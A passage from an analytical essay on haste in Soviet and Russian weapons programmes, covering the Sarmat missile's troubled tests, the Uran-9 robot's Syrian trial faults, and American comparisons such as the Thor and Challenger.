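| May 2026 | First regiment on duty by the end of 2026 | 2 | 3 |

Most of these statements appear in The Insider's *Russia declared its Sarmat ICBM to be ready*. An earlier plan was for the missile to enter service between 2018 and 2020, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Upgrade Underway for Russian Silos to Receive New Sarmat ICBM*. That article also uses satellite images to show that builders were still working on many of the first regiment's silos when Putin was promising deployment soon.

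Sarmat's flight tests fell behind schedule. The Carnegie Endowment reports that political pressure grew sharply in 2021, when Russia had planned three launches. Managers cut the plan to one launch, then postponed it to April 2022. It succeeded, and Dmitry Rogozin, then head of the space agency Roscosmos, promised at least three more that year, but none took place. A launch in February 2023 failed. In September 2024 a missile exploded in its silo at Plesetsk, destroying the silo. *Russia's Sarmat Test Failure*, from the London defence institute RUSI, suggested a propulsion fault but cautioned that outsiders could not be sure of the cause. Testing then moved to an operational missile base in the Orenburg region, where in November 2025 another missile lost control on leaving its silo and crashed nearby. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Tests New Heavy Missile* counts at least three failures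 since the first success. A second test flight succeeded on 12 May 2026.

Leaked letters published in July 2026 describe what happened on the industrial side. Dallas Analytics, a Ukrainian company, obtained them, and The Moscow Times' *Sarmat Missile Held Back By Repeated Delays Despite Kremlin Boasts* (2026) analyses them with help from outside specialists. In October 2022, two months before Putin's deadline, the Makeyev bureau ordered a factory to send the first components to the missile division at Uzhur in Siberia. The forces had asked for two wagons, but the railway had only one that was suitable. The first component travelled without its *formulyar*, the logbook that certifies a part's condition and working life, and nobody had agreed a price. A second missile, assembled that December, could not leave the plant because it lacked similar papers.

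The company is from a country at war with Russia and has every reason to publish material that embarrasses Moscow. Still, Putin conceded in October 2025 that the missile was not on duty, as the letters suggest. The letters are less clear about haste. The Moscow Times takes the missing logbook as a possible sign that people were cutting corners to meet the Kremlin's deadline. According to The Insider's summary, the investigators blamed bureaucratic chaos and dependence on single suppliers. Both may be true, since a factory ordered to ship at once will ship without the paperwork its bureaucracy has failed to produce. However, someone did refuse to send the second missile without documents, which counts against the worst interpretation. A missing logbook also leaves less evidence that a part works, but it doesn't show that the part is faulty.

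The Sarmat missile raised the question of haste again in 2026. After its May launch, the commander of the missile forces, Sergei Karakayev, told Putin that the launch cleared the way for the first regiment to go on duty at Uzhur by the end of the year (The Moscow Times, *Russia Slates Sarmat ICBM Deployment for Late 2026*, 2026). Twenty-five days later a satellite photographed loading equipment at an open silo there. The International Institute for Strategic Studies published its analysis of the pictures in November. One vehicle had its loading platform raised and empty, and another carried a red cover of the kind that protects missile sections in transit. Crews might also have fitted a payload, since there was a crane nearby. But no image shows the missile itself (Shoaib, *Satellite photos reveal Russia's "Satan II" nuke may have entered service*, 2026). Equipment photographed at the Orenburg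 base on 22 October may be a sign of another test (Militarnyi, *Russia Begins Combat Deployment of RS-28 Sarmat Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles*, 2026).

By late November 2026, Russia had probably begun to put the Sarmat into silos after two successful flights and at least three unsuccessful ones. The R-16 had a much longer test record before its acceptance, with twenty flights, eight of them normal.

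In Russia a missile can stand in a silo on "experimental" duty while its tests continue, so the forces have not necessarily skipped the Sarmat's trials altogether. The Carnegie Endowment expected formal acceptance to come several years after any announcement, with test launches continuing in the meantime, as happened with the Bulava. The institute's own post about its analysis, quoted in Defence24's *Satellite images leave no doubt. Russia is deploying Sarmat missiles* (2026), also says that more flight trials may take place to ease worries about reliability.

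Russia also has a reason to hurry besides prestige. Militarnyi notes that it has extended the lives of its old liquid-fuelled missiles by more than 20 years, so each year that Sarmat is delayed leaves it relying on weapons that are becoming risky. A commander could reasonably prefer a few unproven missiles to none. Deterrence also depends partly on what the other side believes, and American planners have to assume that a Sarmat in a silo might fly. That reduces both the drawbacks of deploying it early and the benefits of testing it well.

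The Sarmat meets the first criterion, because leaders named dates that bore no relation to the test record. Those dates slipped by years, as the R-7's had, but officials also announced success before achieving it, which Korolev and Riabikov did not do in 1957. The missile also meets the second criterion, since the forces ordered parts to the operational base after a single flight and seem to have loaded a silo before the trials were over. There is no good evidence on the third, because nobody outside knows what caused the failures or whether engineers had fixed them.

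### What outlived the Soviet system

| Programme | Date set by politics | Test steps skipped or merged | Known faults accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-16 (1960) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| K-19 (1958–61) | Probably | No clear evidence | Possibly |
| Soyuz 1 (1967) | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| N1 (1969–72) | Yes, but the date moved | Yes | Partly: engines that crews could not fire before flight |
| Vostok-2M at Plesetsk (1980) | No | No | No |
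| Bulava (2005–) | Weak evidence | Yes | No evidence |
| Burevestnik (2017–) | Possibly | Unclear | Possibly |
| Sarmat (2017–) | Yes, but the date moved | Yes | Unclear |

Two of the three Russian programmes count as rushed on the second criterion, and one of them on the first as well, so the habit of shortening trials did not end in 1991. In 1960 and 1967, managers went ahead with an unready vehicle for political reasons, and people died as a result. In the Russian programmes, the weapon usually missed its date instead, and officials made an announcement to cover the delay. For example, nobody seems to have launched a Sarmat in late December 2022 to keep Putin's promise.

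Money probably explains part of the change. The Soviet missile industry could fly 22 R-16s in nine months and keep going after losing half of them. Only five Sarmat launches are known in about four years, so each failure matters more and managers have a stronger reason to delay. The same scarcity makes it tempting to count a weapon as ready after two successes. Russian haste therefore now affects the decision to issue a weapon more than its launches, where it is harder for outsiders to see and any harm comes later.

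Outsiders also learn of failures sooner. No Soviet magazine described the R-16 explosion for almost three decades, but commercial satellites showed the crater at Plesetsk within days in September 2024. Somebody filmed the crash of November 2025. The Kremlin can still refuse to comment, as it did then, but it can no longer keep such a failure from engineers and officers in other programmes.

### Remembered failures and forgotten successes

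Every programme in the table except the R-16 is there because something went wrong with it and somebody wrote about it. The table is therefore a poor guide to how often Soviet and Russian managers hurried, and an even worse guide to how often hurrying led to disaster.

Some rushed programmes worked. In July 1961 Khrushchev told his physicists to prepare a very large hydrogen bomb. By 30 October, while a Party congress was sitting in Moscow, they had designed, built and exploded the 50-megaton device later known as the Tsar Bomba. The date was political, but the bomb performed as its designers had calculated. In October 1964 the Soviet Union launched three men without spacesuits in Voskhod 1, a capsule derived from a one-man craft, to beat the Americans to a multi-person flight. They landed safely. If the cabin had leaked, historians would probably cite the flight alongside Soyuz 1 as an example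 of Soviet recklessness.

The Yars, a solid-fuelled land missile from Solomonov's institute, is a closer match for the Sarmat. Russia began deploying it around 2010 after only three publicly known test flights, all successful. Judged only by the number of tests, it looks as hurried as the Sarmat, but it descended from the Topol-M, which had already flown many times, so its designers could carry over much of what they knew. Few writers ask whether the Yars's trials were long enough, because little has gone wrong with it in public.

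Secrecy biases the sample in the other direction. Soviet censors suppressed news of failures, including those of uncrewed space probes, so the failures that became known were mostly those that killed many people or were detected by foreign sensors. Failures that leave no wreckage, such as that of the early-warning satellites behind the 1983 false alarm, are the easiest to miss. Some rushed programmes had faults that never mattered, and others may have had faults that no outsider has heard of.

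Hindsight also distorts the evidence. Witnesses recall warnings and telephone calls from Moscow more readily after an accident than after a success, and investigators are more likely to look for them. The evidence of haste on Soyuz 1 holds up despite this, because the three failed flights were on record before Komarov took off. The evidence for K-19 is weaker, since much of what is said about haste in the shipyard comes from people who already knew how the voyage had ended.

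A fair test would take every missile type that the Soviet Union and Russia accepted into service, count its flights and failures before acceptance, and compare those numbers with its later performance. A published launch log provides the pre-acceptance numbers for the R-16. The Sarmat's flights are easy to count because there have been five or fewer, but the comparison will not be possible until crews have been launching it from their own silos for some years.

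## What the Uran-9 trial in Syria showed

Outsiders can count a missile's launches and usually tell which failed, but they can do neither for a ground robot. Almost everything publicly known about the Uran-9's performance in Syria comes from a list of faults that Anisimov presented at a conference in April 2018. The list is detailed, but English-language writers have mostly copied it from one another, and some introduced errors.

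### A small tank steered by radio

The Uran-9 is a tracked vehicle five metres long that weighs 12 tonnes, about a quarter of the weight of a modern tank. According to Overt Defense's *Russia's Killer UGV "Not Able to Perform the Assigned Tasks"* (2019), it carries a 30 mm autocannon, a machine gun and either four Ataka anti-tank missiles or up to a dozen Shmel rockets, which kill by blast and heat. Its armour stops bullets and shell splinters. Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia's unmanned mini-tank* describes its job as reconnaissance and fire support for counter-terrorist units and for troops in towns, so its designers expected it to work among buildings.

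Writers disagree about who made the Uran-9. Overt Defense names the Kalashnikov company, while topwar.ru's *РТК «Уран-3» вышел на испытания* ("The Uran-3 robot has gone to trials") credits the earlier Uran robots to an enterprise called the 766th UPTK. The 766th UPTK may have designed the Uran-9 and Kalashnikov sold it, since Kalashnikov's director later spoke for it in public.

The robot has no crew. Operators at a forward control post steer it and aim its weapons by radio, using pictures from its cameras. Bendett reports that the designers wanted it to work up to 3 kilometres from its operator, and that a team of three or four robots could extend this to 6 kilometres. The distance protects the operators, who are out of range of rifles and most machine guns at 3 kilometres but within range of them at 400 metres.

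The Uran-9 had little autonomy. Kohanets, in *From Hype to Humiliation*, credits it with some ability to carry on alone after losing the signal, and to find and engage targets without manual direction, but he does not say that anyone has demonstrated either. Thomas concluded from Russian military writing that full autonomy was a goal Russian robots had not yet reached. None of Anisimov's published findings concerns how well software chose targets. The trial tested a radio link, optics, guns and tracks, so it is weak evidence about how Russia tests artificial intelligence, although the American commission on AI mentioned the robots in Syria when it made its case on that subject.

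It is unclear when the robot went to Syria. Army Recognition's *Strong failures of Russian Uran-9 unmanned ground vehicle in Syria* (2018) gives May 2017, while StrategyPage's *Murphy's Law* (2019) reports that Russia sent two vehicles in 2016. The Russian military did not disclose the trial until May 2018, according to The National Interest's *This Is the Robot Tank Russia Used in Syria*, a month after Anisimov had described the faults to specialists. The robot also appeared in the Victory Day parade on Red Square that May. SOFREP's *Russia claims its unmanned drone tank has seen combat in Syria* reports that the ministry said it had earned its place through operations in Syria.

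It is also uncertain whether the Uran-9 ever fired at an enemy there. Bendett said at the time that such a trial should have been big news in Russia because the country was so proud of the machine, but that it might have taken place in secret.

### Anisimov's list and its translations

The conference, the tenth in an annual series on defence and security, was held from 3 to 6 April 2018 at the Kuznetsov Naval Academy in St Petersburg. Defence Blog reported Anisimov's findings in English in June, and most later accounts repeat that report. btvtinfo (2019), a blog on armoured vehicles, posted what reads like a rough translation of the list itself, including several faults that Defence Blog left out.

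| Part of the robot | What went wrong | What the testers recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Radio control | Reliable only at short range among low buildings | 300–500 m on average |
| Radio control | Operators lost control of the vehicle | 17 times for up to a minute, twice for up to 1.5 hours |
| 30 mm cannon | "Delays" and a failure | Six delays, one failure |
| Anti-tank missiles | Faults in the launch circuits | Eight cases |
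| Thermal sight | Stopped working | Two cases |
| Weapons and sights | No stabilisation, so the robot had to halt to fire | A feature of the design |
| Cameras and sights | Could not find and identify targets far away | 2 km at most |
| OCH-4 optical station | Missed enemy sights and gave false signals | "Multiple" false signals |
| Operators' screens | Black and white, low resolution | A feature of the design |
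| Running gear | Unreliable rollers and suspension springs | No count |

The control range is the best-known figure from the trial and the one most distorted by copying. Army Recognition says that operators had to stay within "about 33 to 54 meters" of the robot among high-rise buildings, while btvtinfo, Defence Blog and Bendett all give 300 to 500 metres among low-rise ones. Since 300 and 500 metres are 328 and 547 yards, somebody probably converted the figures and then lost a digit. The error makes the range look ten times shorter than it was, and wrongly describing the buildings as high-rise makes the failure easier to excuse.

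The cannon's "delays" are probably a mistranslation too. The Russian word *zaderzhka* means a delay, but soldiers also use it for a stoppage, when a gun jams and has to be cleared. Six jams are an ordinary mechanical problem, while six delays suggest a control system that was slow to respond to commands. According to Kohanets, analysts at the British arms company BAE Systems also wrote of "significant delays" when the robot carried out orders to fire. Either they knew of a second fault or they had read the same translation.

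Overt Defense reports that a Spanish defence analyst published copies of BAE's internal assessment. It may not be independent evidence about the trial, because Kohanets quotes nothing from it that goes clearly beyond Anisimov's list. BAE also builds armoured vehicles, so it had no reason to be generous to a competitor.

Anisimov's conclusion has also changed in the retelling. The National Interest quotes Defence Blog's original wording, in which he said that modern Russian combat ground robots could not perform their tasks in "the classical types of combat operations". Kohanets applies this conclusion only to the Uran-9 and omits the limit to classical operations. Anisimov was therefore more critical of Russian robots in general than many readers think, but he left open the possibility that they might be useful in unusual missions.

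Even a perfect translation would not supply the totals needed to judge most of these failures. Seventeen short losses of control would be alarming in ten hours of driving but tolerable in five hundred, and no account gives the hours driven. Nor can the eight launch faults be judged without the number of attempted launches. The two long losses of control are serious however long the vehicle was driven, because together they may have left an armed vehicle out of its operators' control for three hours, compared with 17 minutes at most for all the short ones.

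### Why the faults appeared in Syria

A radio signal that carries video needs a fairly clear path between the aerials, and walls weaken or block it, so the maker's figure of 3 kilometres may have been true for open ground. When Bendett rewatched a video of the robot's earlier trials, it showed a large field with a few obstacles, where the operators could see the robot and their aerial had a clear path to it. A later Russian robot, a converted T-72 tank called the Shturm, also repeatedly lost its link at an exercise in 2026, according to 24tv.ua's *Российский роботизированный Т-72 застрял в грязи во время показательных учений* ("Russian robotic T-72 got stuck in mud during demonstration exercises").

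StrategyPage blames a lack of bandwidth, the amount of data a link can carry each second. The operators needed live pictures from several sensors while they sent commands to the tracks and weapons, and the encrypted link could not keep up. StrategyPage is a weak source, but this explanation fits other evidence. Engineers can shrink a video signal by dropping colour and detail, which would account for the poor screens. The manufacturer also later said it was working on bandwidth. Walls can reduce bandwidth too, because a weakened signal carries less data.

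Neither explanation easily accounts for an outage of an hour and a half. A moving robot that passes behind a house should regain contact on the other side. But if it halts when the signal drops, it stays out of contact until somebody moves the aerial or walks over to fetch it. Soviet radio-controlled tanks of the 1930s stopped and waited for the signal to return, as the Russian government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta recalled in October 2026. Their radios reached 500 to 1,000 metres, less in bad weather, and hills and power lines interfered with them. If the Uran-9 behaved similarly, the outages lasted so long because its designers had programmed it to stop, and a more independent robot would have backed out. Anisimov's published findings do not settle this, and an equipment fault is also possible.

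The gun trouble is more surprising, because the 2A72 cannon was already a mature weapon and also arms Russian infantry fighting vehicles. The fault probably lay in how the engineers had mounted and fed it, or in dirt. A soldier can clear a jam from inside a crewed vehicle, but somebody has to walk up to a robot to do it, possibly under fire. On a test range that takes a minute, so a jam matters little. Launch circuits are also easier to keep working on a range, where technicians can check the contacts before each shot. In Syria the missiles had to work after days of dust, heat and vibration.

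The running gear probably failed because rollers and springs wear out over many kilometres on rubble and asphalt. A demonstration on a field covers too few kilometres to reveal this wear. According to Defence Blog, the chassis was also unsuitable for prolonged ground combat and needed frequent field repairs. A driver on board would feel or hear a failing roller and slow down, but an operator watching a grainy picture from half a kilometre away would not notice the problem until the track came off.

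The optical problems also depended on the setting. Targets on a range usually stand where the testers put them, and the operators know roughly where to look. Devices that search for enemy sights generally detect light reflected from lenses. If the OCH-4 works this way, the many windows, headlamps and pieces of broken glass in a Syrian street would cause far more false detections than an empty field.

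The robot's designers knew that they had left out a stabiliser, which keeps a gun and its sight on target while the vehicle pitches and rolls. Soviet tanks had carried stabilisers since the 1950s. The video of the earlier trials gave outsiders a hint, because the robot fired its machine guns on the move but its cannon only when halted. Bendett still called the failure to hit targets with the cannon in motion the truly unexpected problem in Syria, probably because two years of advertising had led people to expect the robot to perform like a tank. The designers may have omitted the stabiliser to save weight or money, which are better reasons than haste, but the cannon would be just as inaccurate on the move in a street fight.

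Only some of the problems on the list therefore required a war to find. Testers could have learned the control range in an afternoon by driving the robot behind a few concrete buildings in Russia. Track wear would have taken longer to show, but did not require combat. Syria combined all of these conditions, with operators who had to make decisions using a bad screen.

### Ten to fifteen years

Anisimov forecast that uncrewed military systems would be unable to fight effectively for the next 10 to 15 years, or until some time between 2028 and 2033. He doubted that remote operators could understand what was happening around a robot and react in time. He also listed weaknesses common to such machines everywhere, including short communication range, little automation in command and repair, and difficulty telling friend from foe. Until then, he thought, robots were best used for a single mission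 from a fixed position, with mechanics close by. He thought they should fight alongside other troops, never alone, because a breakdown could wreck the whole operation.

He expected progress to come from secure radio channels, better optics and small navigation systems that could work without satellites. Such navigation systems would make a robot less dependent on its operator. The trial's most direct connection with AI is therefore that the bad radio link it exposed led him to recommend more autonomy.

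Anisimov's forecast looks half right in 2026. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia's army of robots* (2026), Ukraine used ground robots on 22,000 missions in about three months to evacuate the wounded, bring up supplies and do some fighting. But most of the robots it describes are small and expendable. Anisimov was judging machines like the Uran-9, which were supposed to do the work of an armoured vehicle, and no such robot has yet proved able to fight regularly in a town. He was also generalising from one vehicle, and none of the accounts explains how he arrived at 10 to 15 years.

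### The maker's reply and the claim of acceptance

In September 2018, an unnamed industry source told Jane's that the robot had "demonstrated high performance in an operational environment" in Syria, according to C4Defence's *Russia's Uran-9 to be upgraded* (2018). The source added that engineers were working to improve its range, response time and data bandwidth. Anisimov's control figures implied weaknesses in these same areas, so the source conceded much of the criticism despite claiming high performance. The engineers had also fitted a dozen Shmel rockets. Extra firepower does little for a robot whose operators keep losing control of it, but it is easier to add than a better radio link and more likely to impress buyers at arms fairs.

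On 24 January 2019, the American military news site Task & Purpose published *Russia's Robot Tank Sucks, But Its Military Is Adopting It Anyway* (Keller, 2019), which reported that the Russian army had adopted the Uran-9. Keller's source was Vladimir Dmitriev, Kalashnikov's general director, who had told Russian state media that the army had accepted the robot and spoke of a first production order. Later writers, including Kohanets, say it was accepted into service in 2019.

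Senior officers later described the Uran-9 as still on trial. In September 2021 the Defence Ministry announced that it had used the robot in the battle formations of ordinary army units for the first time, during the Zapad-2021 exercise with Belarus (Коммерсантъ, *Российские военные впервые применили роботов «Уран-9» и «Нерехта» на учениях* ["Russian military uses Uran-9 and Nerekhta robots in exercises for the first time"], 2021). A few weeks later General Oleg Salyukov, who commanded the Ground Forces, said that they would accept the robot during 2022, after a period of "experimental military service". Cranny-Evans (2021) reports that large-scale tests in 2022 would also help decide how many to buy.

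The army can hardly have completed the formal decision in January 2019 if its commander was still promising it in October 2021. Dmitriev may have meant a small first batch, or a decision the ministry had not yet finalised. He was also selling the robot, and describing it as "in service with the Russian army" would help him sell it abroad. Salyukov spoke for the buyer, so his account deserves more weight.

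The exercise does not show whether the engineers had fixed the robot. According to the ministry, Uran-9s on the Mulino range destroyed mock troops and armour 3 to 5 kilometres away with missiles, rockets, cannon and machine guns. The missiles can reach that far, but a 7.62 mm machine gun cannot hit anything useful at 3 kilometres. In Syria the robot could not identify a target beyond 2 kilometres, so either the engineers had greatly improved the sights or the operators already knew where the targets were. The robots also fought from defensive positions and covered infantry as it moved, which is a much easier test than an attack through a town. The ministry's statement, as Коммерсантъ quotes it, does not give the distance between the robots and their operators, which is the figure needed to answer Anisimov.

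### Missing from Ukraine

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, less than five months after Salyukov's interview. That month, in *Russian Military Autonomy in a Ukraine Conflict*, Edmonds and Bendett (2022) expected Russia to use many of the uncrewed systems it had tested in Syria. As far as anybody outside Russia can tell, it has not used the Uran-9 in Ukraine. In October 2025 Kohanets, relaying Defence Blog, wrote that there had been no verified combat use, and in May 2026 Ukrainska Pravda wrote that the robot had disappeared from view.

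Both are Ukrainian outlets, and Kohanets writes for one with state backing, so they might enjoy reporting a Russian embarrassment. But if Ukrainian soldiers had destroyed a Uran-9, the same outlets would have had good reason to show it. Ukrainska Pravda notes that the destruction of ground robots is almost always caught on video, and that a project tracking such images had counted at least 69 Russian robots lost. A 12-tonne vehicle with missile launchers on its turret would be hard to miss. vpk.name's *Россия применяет на фронте уже 20 типов роботов* ("Russia already uses 20 types of robot at the front"), a Russian article that argues Russia is ahead in ground robots, cites the same judgement from the Ukrainian research group State Watch, that the Uran-9 and similar projects had remained mainly demonstration pieces.

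The Uran-9 did not attract foreign buyers either. Officers from Myanmar watched demonstrations over several years, but no public contract followed, according to Kohanets. The Uran name is still used for smaller engineering vehicles, including the mine-clearing Uran-3, which Russian troops were testing in March 2026.

Russia's reasons for not using the Uran-9 in Ukraine can only be inferred. Ukrainska Pravda suggests that ground robots were not much needed early in the war, before drones made the roads behind the front so dangerous. Russia may also have owned only a handful. In one reported case, its soldiers packed a remotely controlled T-55, a tank designed in the 1950s, with up to 3 tonnes of explosives and sent it at Ukrainian positions. That is very close to the one-way mission against a fixed target that Anisimov had recommended for robots in 2018, but the army used a cheap old tank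 for it instead of the Uran-9.

### Sent too early, or tested properly?

Critics can reasonably argue that Russia sent the robot to war before it was ready. Keller, citing Jane's, reports that the Uran-9 was not due to finish its operational evaluation until the end of 2018, after the Syrian trial was over. Its managers had therefore sent it into a combat zone before testing was complete. They had either not checked the radio among buildings at home, or had checked it and sent the robot anyway. The missing stabiliser was certainly a known weakness. If the army had really accepted the robot in January 2019, nine months after Anisimov's report and with no published evidence that the fixes worked, the programme would meet the third criterion for a rushed programme, which is that known faults were accepted to save time.

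That case rests mostly on the acceptance claim, which Salyukov's statement undermines. No source describes a political deadline for the Syrian deployment. The parade came afterwards, and the ministry could have shown the robot there without deploying it first. The second criterion is harder to judge. Skipping a test among buildings in Russia would meet it, but the lack of any mention in a few short accounts is weak evidence that no such test took place.

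The detail in Anisimov's list suggests that Syria was a trial. Somebody counted seventeen short losses of control, separated them from two long ones, and noted each fault in the launch circuits. Soldiers using a bad weapon in battle seldom keep such records. If StrategyPage is right that only two vehicles went, the small number also fits a trial. Nawrotek's *Rosyjski poligon w Syrii* (2019), written for a Polish military research institute, treats the whole Syrian campaign as a chance for Russia to try its newest weapons in combat.

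Russia was partly open about the Uran-9's shortcomings. Anisimov criticised the robot in public under his own name, and the state news agency RIA Novosti ran a story on the shortcomings on 19 June 2018. Russian engineers elsewhere could therefore read about them, whereas designers in another Soviet bureau probably could not read the R-16's circuit diagrams. The senior officials who decided what to buy did not repeat the criticism in public and stayed positive. The Moscow Times' *New Russian Warplanes and Missiles Beat Expectations in Syria, Official Says* quotes Yury Borisov, then a deputy prime minister, praising the air-defence systems and aircraft that had been used in the war.

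The ministry's later actions matter more than its officials' statements. It did not order the robot in large numbers, was still planning experiments three and a half years after Anisimov spoke, and seems to have kept the robot out of the war in Ukraine, Russia's largest since 1945. A buyer that took a bad test result seriously would act this way. The ministry may also have lost interest for other reasons, such as cost or the arrival of cheap drones, and no public document links the decision to the trial.

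The trial was still a poor way to learn how buildings affect radio control. A mock town in Russia would have exposed the short control range without putting a robot armed with a cannon and missiles on a Syrian street, where its operators could lose control of it for up to an hour and a half. The published accounts mention no civilian casualties and no shots fired during an outage, but they also do not mention anyone responsible for checking.

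## Whether dictatorship or rivalry explains the haste

American Cold War programmes can help to separate the effects of dictatorship from those of rivalry, because the United States was in the same rivalry as the Soviet Union but was a democracy. Accidents in democracies that were not racing a rival are also useful for comparison.

### The Titan I at Vandenberg

On 3 December 1960, forty days after the R-16 exploded, a Titan I intercontinental missile blew up in its silo at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. It was fully loaded with kerosene and liquid oxygen, according to the Cape Canaveral Space Force Museum's *VAFB Operational Silo Test Facility (OSTF)*. The crew had raised the missile on the silo's elevator as an exercise, and as they lowered it the elevator collapsed and the missile fell to the bottom. The blast threw a service tower out of the silo, and the Air Force never repaired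 the site. Nobody was hurt.

The Space Review credits American limits on access and calls Soviet safety standards "far more lax". But the Soviet range also had access rules, which its officers did not feel able to enforce against a marshal. The limits at Vandenberg held either because somebody there had the authority to keep people out or because nobody of Nedelin's rank wanted to come in.

The propellants also made a difference. Liquid oxygen boils away, so crews loaded the Titan I shortly before they needed it, and they had to be able to empty the tanks again if an exercise ended with the missile back in its silo. The R-16's crew had no procedure for draining their missile, which is partly why men were working on it with its tanks full.

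More than one American missile exploded without casualties, which makes luck a less likely explanation. *The 6555th, Chapter III, Section 6*, a history of an Air Force launch unit, records a Titan I exploding on its pad at Cape Canaveral in August 1959 and another failing at launch that December. Neither is known to have killed anybody, which suggests that the rules worked. Luck did play a part at Beale Air Force Base in May 1962. According to Amy Heiden's *Beale 851-C Titan 1 Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Base, California*, a personal website and so a weak source, a crew found an oxygen leak in a silo and reached the surface minutes before the missile exploded.

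American rules protected people better during launches than during repairs. In August 1965 a fire broke out in a Titan II silo near Searcy, Arkansas, while 55 civilian workmen were overhauling it with the missile still in place. The power failed, so nobody could open the 700-ton lid, and two men got stuck on the only ladder, blocking those behind them. Only two workmen escaped. Time's *Disasters* put the toll at 53 and called the fire the worst accident in US missile history. That account mentions no deadline, so the fire is weak evidence about haste, but it shows that a democracy could also put dozens of people beside a missile with almost no way out.

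The accident physically most similar to the R-16 explosion also happened in a democracy. In August 2003, a Brazilian satellite launcher ignited on its pad at Alcântara three days before its planned launch, killing 21 technicians. Brazil had no military competitor in space. The Titan I comparison is therefore good evidence for strict range rules but weak evidence about regimes, although a dictatorship may find it harder to apply those rules to powerful men.

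### What a dictatorship could add

Dictatorship could make haste more dangerous by keeping bad news from superiors, but the Soviet record on this is mixed. Korolev's colleagues reported the R-7's first failure within a day, and Yangel told the Kremlin about the R-16 explosion the same night. However, the engineers lacked a safe way to object before a launch.

The handling of two missile explosions in October 1960 is only weak evidence that a free press makes concealment harder. On 12 October, an Atlas missile destroyed itself a minute after leaving Vandenberg, and the Air Force told reporters the next day, according to The Press' *Atlas Missile Explodes* (1960). The R-16 exploded twelve days after the Atlas, and Soviet officials hid it. The Atlas failure had injured nobody and was visible 18 miles away, so the Air Force had little to gain by hiding it.

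Courts have limited influence on weapons safety. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1950 that members of the armed forces cannot sue the government for injuries that arise from their service. The 53 men killed at Searcy were civilians working for a contractor, whose insurer expected to pay more than $1 million in benefits. An insurer facing payments of that size has a reason to ask about safety features such as ladders, but not when the dead are soldiers.

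A dictator may also impose dates that suit him personally, like the November 1960 anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution, and nobody can publicly ask him to move them. Elected leaders set political dates too. In 1961 John F. Kennedy promised to land a man on the Moon before the end of the decade, a date he did not take from any engineer's test schedule. Congress and the newspapers could argue about Kennedy's date, though in practice they mostly wanted NASA to meet it.

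### Rivals abroad and rivals at home

If fear of falling behind the Soviet Union made American managers hurry, evidence of it should appear in the late 1950s. GAO's *Findings Resulting from Initial Review of the Ballistic Missile Programs* (1960) describes such a case. The report mainly concerns the Thor, an Air Force intermediate-range missile, and reached Congress in the same month as the Titan I explosion.

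The Air Force had planned to start flying the Thor two months after the first captive test, in which engineers fire an assembled missile fixed to the ground. It called even this a "maximum risk" plan. It then moved the flights forward by seven months, on the contractors' proposals, while the test stands fell ten months behind schedule, partly because the Air Force and the contractor were arguing over who should pay for them. Flight tests therefore began sixteen months before the first captive test, and the auditors called the results unfavourable.

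The Air Force also flew missiles with a fault it knew about. Defects in turbopumps, which feed propellant to the engines, caused eight flight failures across the American programmes. In February 1958 the Army stopped flying its Jupiter missile until engineers had corrected the pumps. It resumed in May and had no more failures of that kind. The Air Force kept flying. It ordered a better part for engines still on the production line but did not change the missiles already built until two more had failed. GAO judged that the Air Force could have avoided one Atlas failure and one Thor failure without delaying the programme.

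The US Air Force's Thor was a rushed programme by the criteria applied to the Soviet cases, since its managers ran test steps out of order and accepted a known fault. The US Army developed the Jupiter in the same years and in response to the same Soviet threat, but it captive-tested every assembled missile before flying it. Rivalry with Moscow therefore cannot explain why the Army waited and the Air Force did not. Nor can the two services' competition to supply the missile, which resembled Yangel's with Korolev, because both services were under that pressure.

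The auditors criticised delay as well as haste. They said the Air Force had taken too long to adopt storable fuels for the Titan, which set back the first improved squadron by five months. They also complained that the Air Force had illegally refused them basic records, claiming privilege rather than military secrecy. An American service could therefore hide its shortcuts from an official inspector, although the inspector could report the refusal to Congress.

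Both countries in the Moon race lost crews within three months. On 27 January 1967 a fire in pure oxygen killed three American astronauts in the Apollo 1 capsule during a ground test, and Komarov died in Soyuz 1 that April. Despite the race, both governments then accepted a delay of about a year and a half or more before flying crews in their new craft again in October 1968. But the Soviet managers had launched Soyuz 1 despite the warning of three failed flights, whereas the Americans had not recognised that a test on an unfuelled rocket was hazardous.

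### The Challenger launch

By 1986 the Moon race was long over, but NASA was still in a hurry. It had flown the Space Shuttle nine times in 1985, planned 15 flights for 1986 and aimed for 24 a year by 1990. On the evening of 27 January, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's solid-fuel boosters, advised NASA by telephone not to launch Challenger the next morning. Cold stiffened the O-rings, the rubber seals between the booster's segments, and no shuttle had flown with them colder than 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12 degrees Celsius). NASA's managers disputed the advice. Thiokol left the call to confer, and its executives then reversed the advice. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

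The engineers had raised formal objections with the right people, without effect. In that respect the decision resembles the one to keep the fuelled R-16 on its pad, if the range commander's account is right.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan does not think NASA's managers knowingly gambled. Her chapter of *NASA Cultures* describes a process she calls the "normalization of deviance". Hot gas had eroded the O-rings on earlier flights, although the design allowed no erosion. Each time, engineers examined the damage, calculated that the seals could withstand more, and flew again. Because erosion on one flight might not recur on the next, they believed they understood the problem. Vaughan traces the pressure to keep flying to money, because the White House and Congress kept NASA short of funds and the agency needed to meet its schedule to secure the next year's budget. NASA did stop flights for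 faults that clearly threatened the shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct, but it paid less attention to ambiguous ones.

This makes the third criterion for haste harder to apply. NASA accepted a known fault partly because of schedule pressure, but most of those involved had stopped seeing it as dangerous. The R-16's managers had known about their leak for only an evening, so they had less time to get used to it.

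Within a week of the Challenger disaster, President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers, a former secretary of state. It was more independent than the R-16's investigators had been, held public hearings and reported that June. Besides the failed seal, it blamed the decision to launch, schedule pressure and a weak safety organisation. Reagan had been due to give his State of the Union address on the evening of the launch, and people suspected that the White House had wanted a shuttle in orbit for it. The commission investigated this and found no outside pressure.

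After the Challenger accident, NASA redesigned the booster joint, set up a new safety office and did not fly the shuttle again for 32 months. The government also took most commercial satellites off the shuttle, which eased the schedule. The inquiry gave some protection to people who had reported problems. Thiokol demoted Allan McDonald, an engineer who had opposed the launch and told the inquiry so, but restored him after members of Congress objected.

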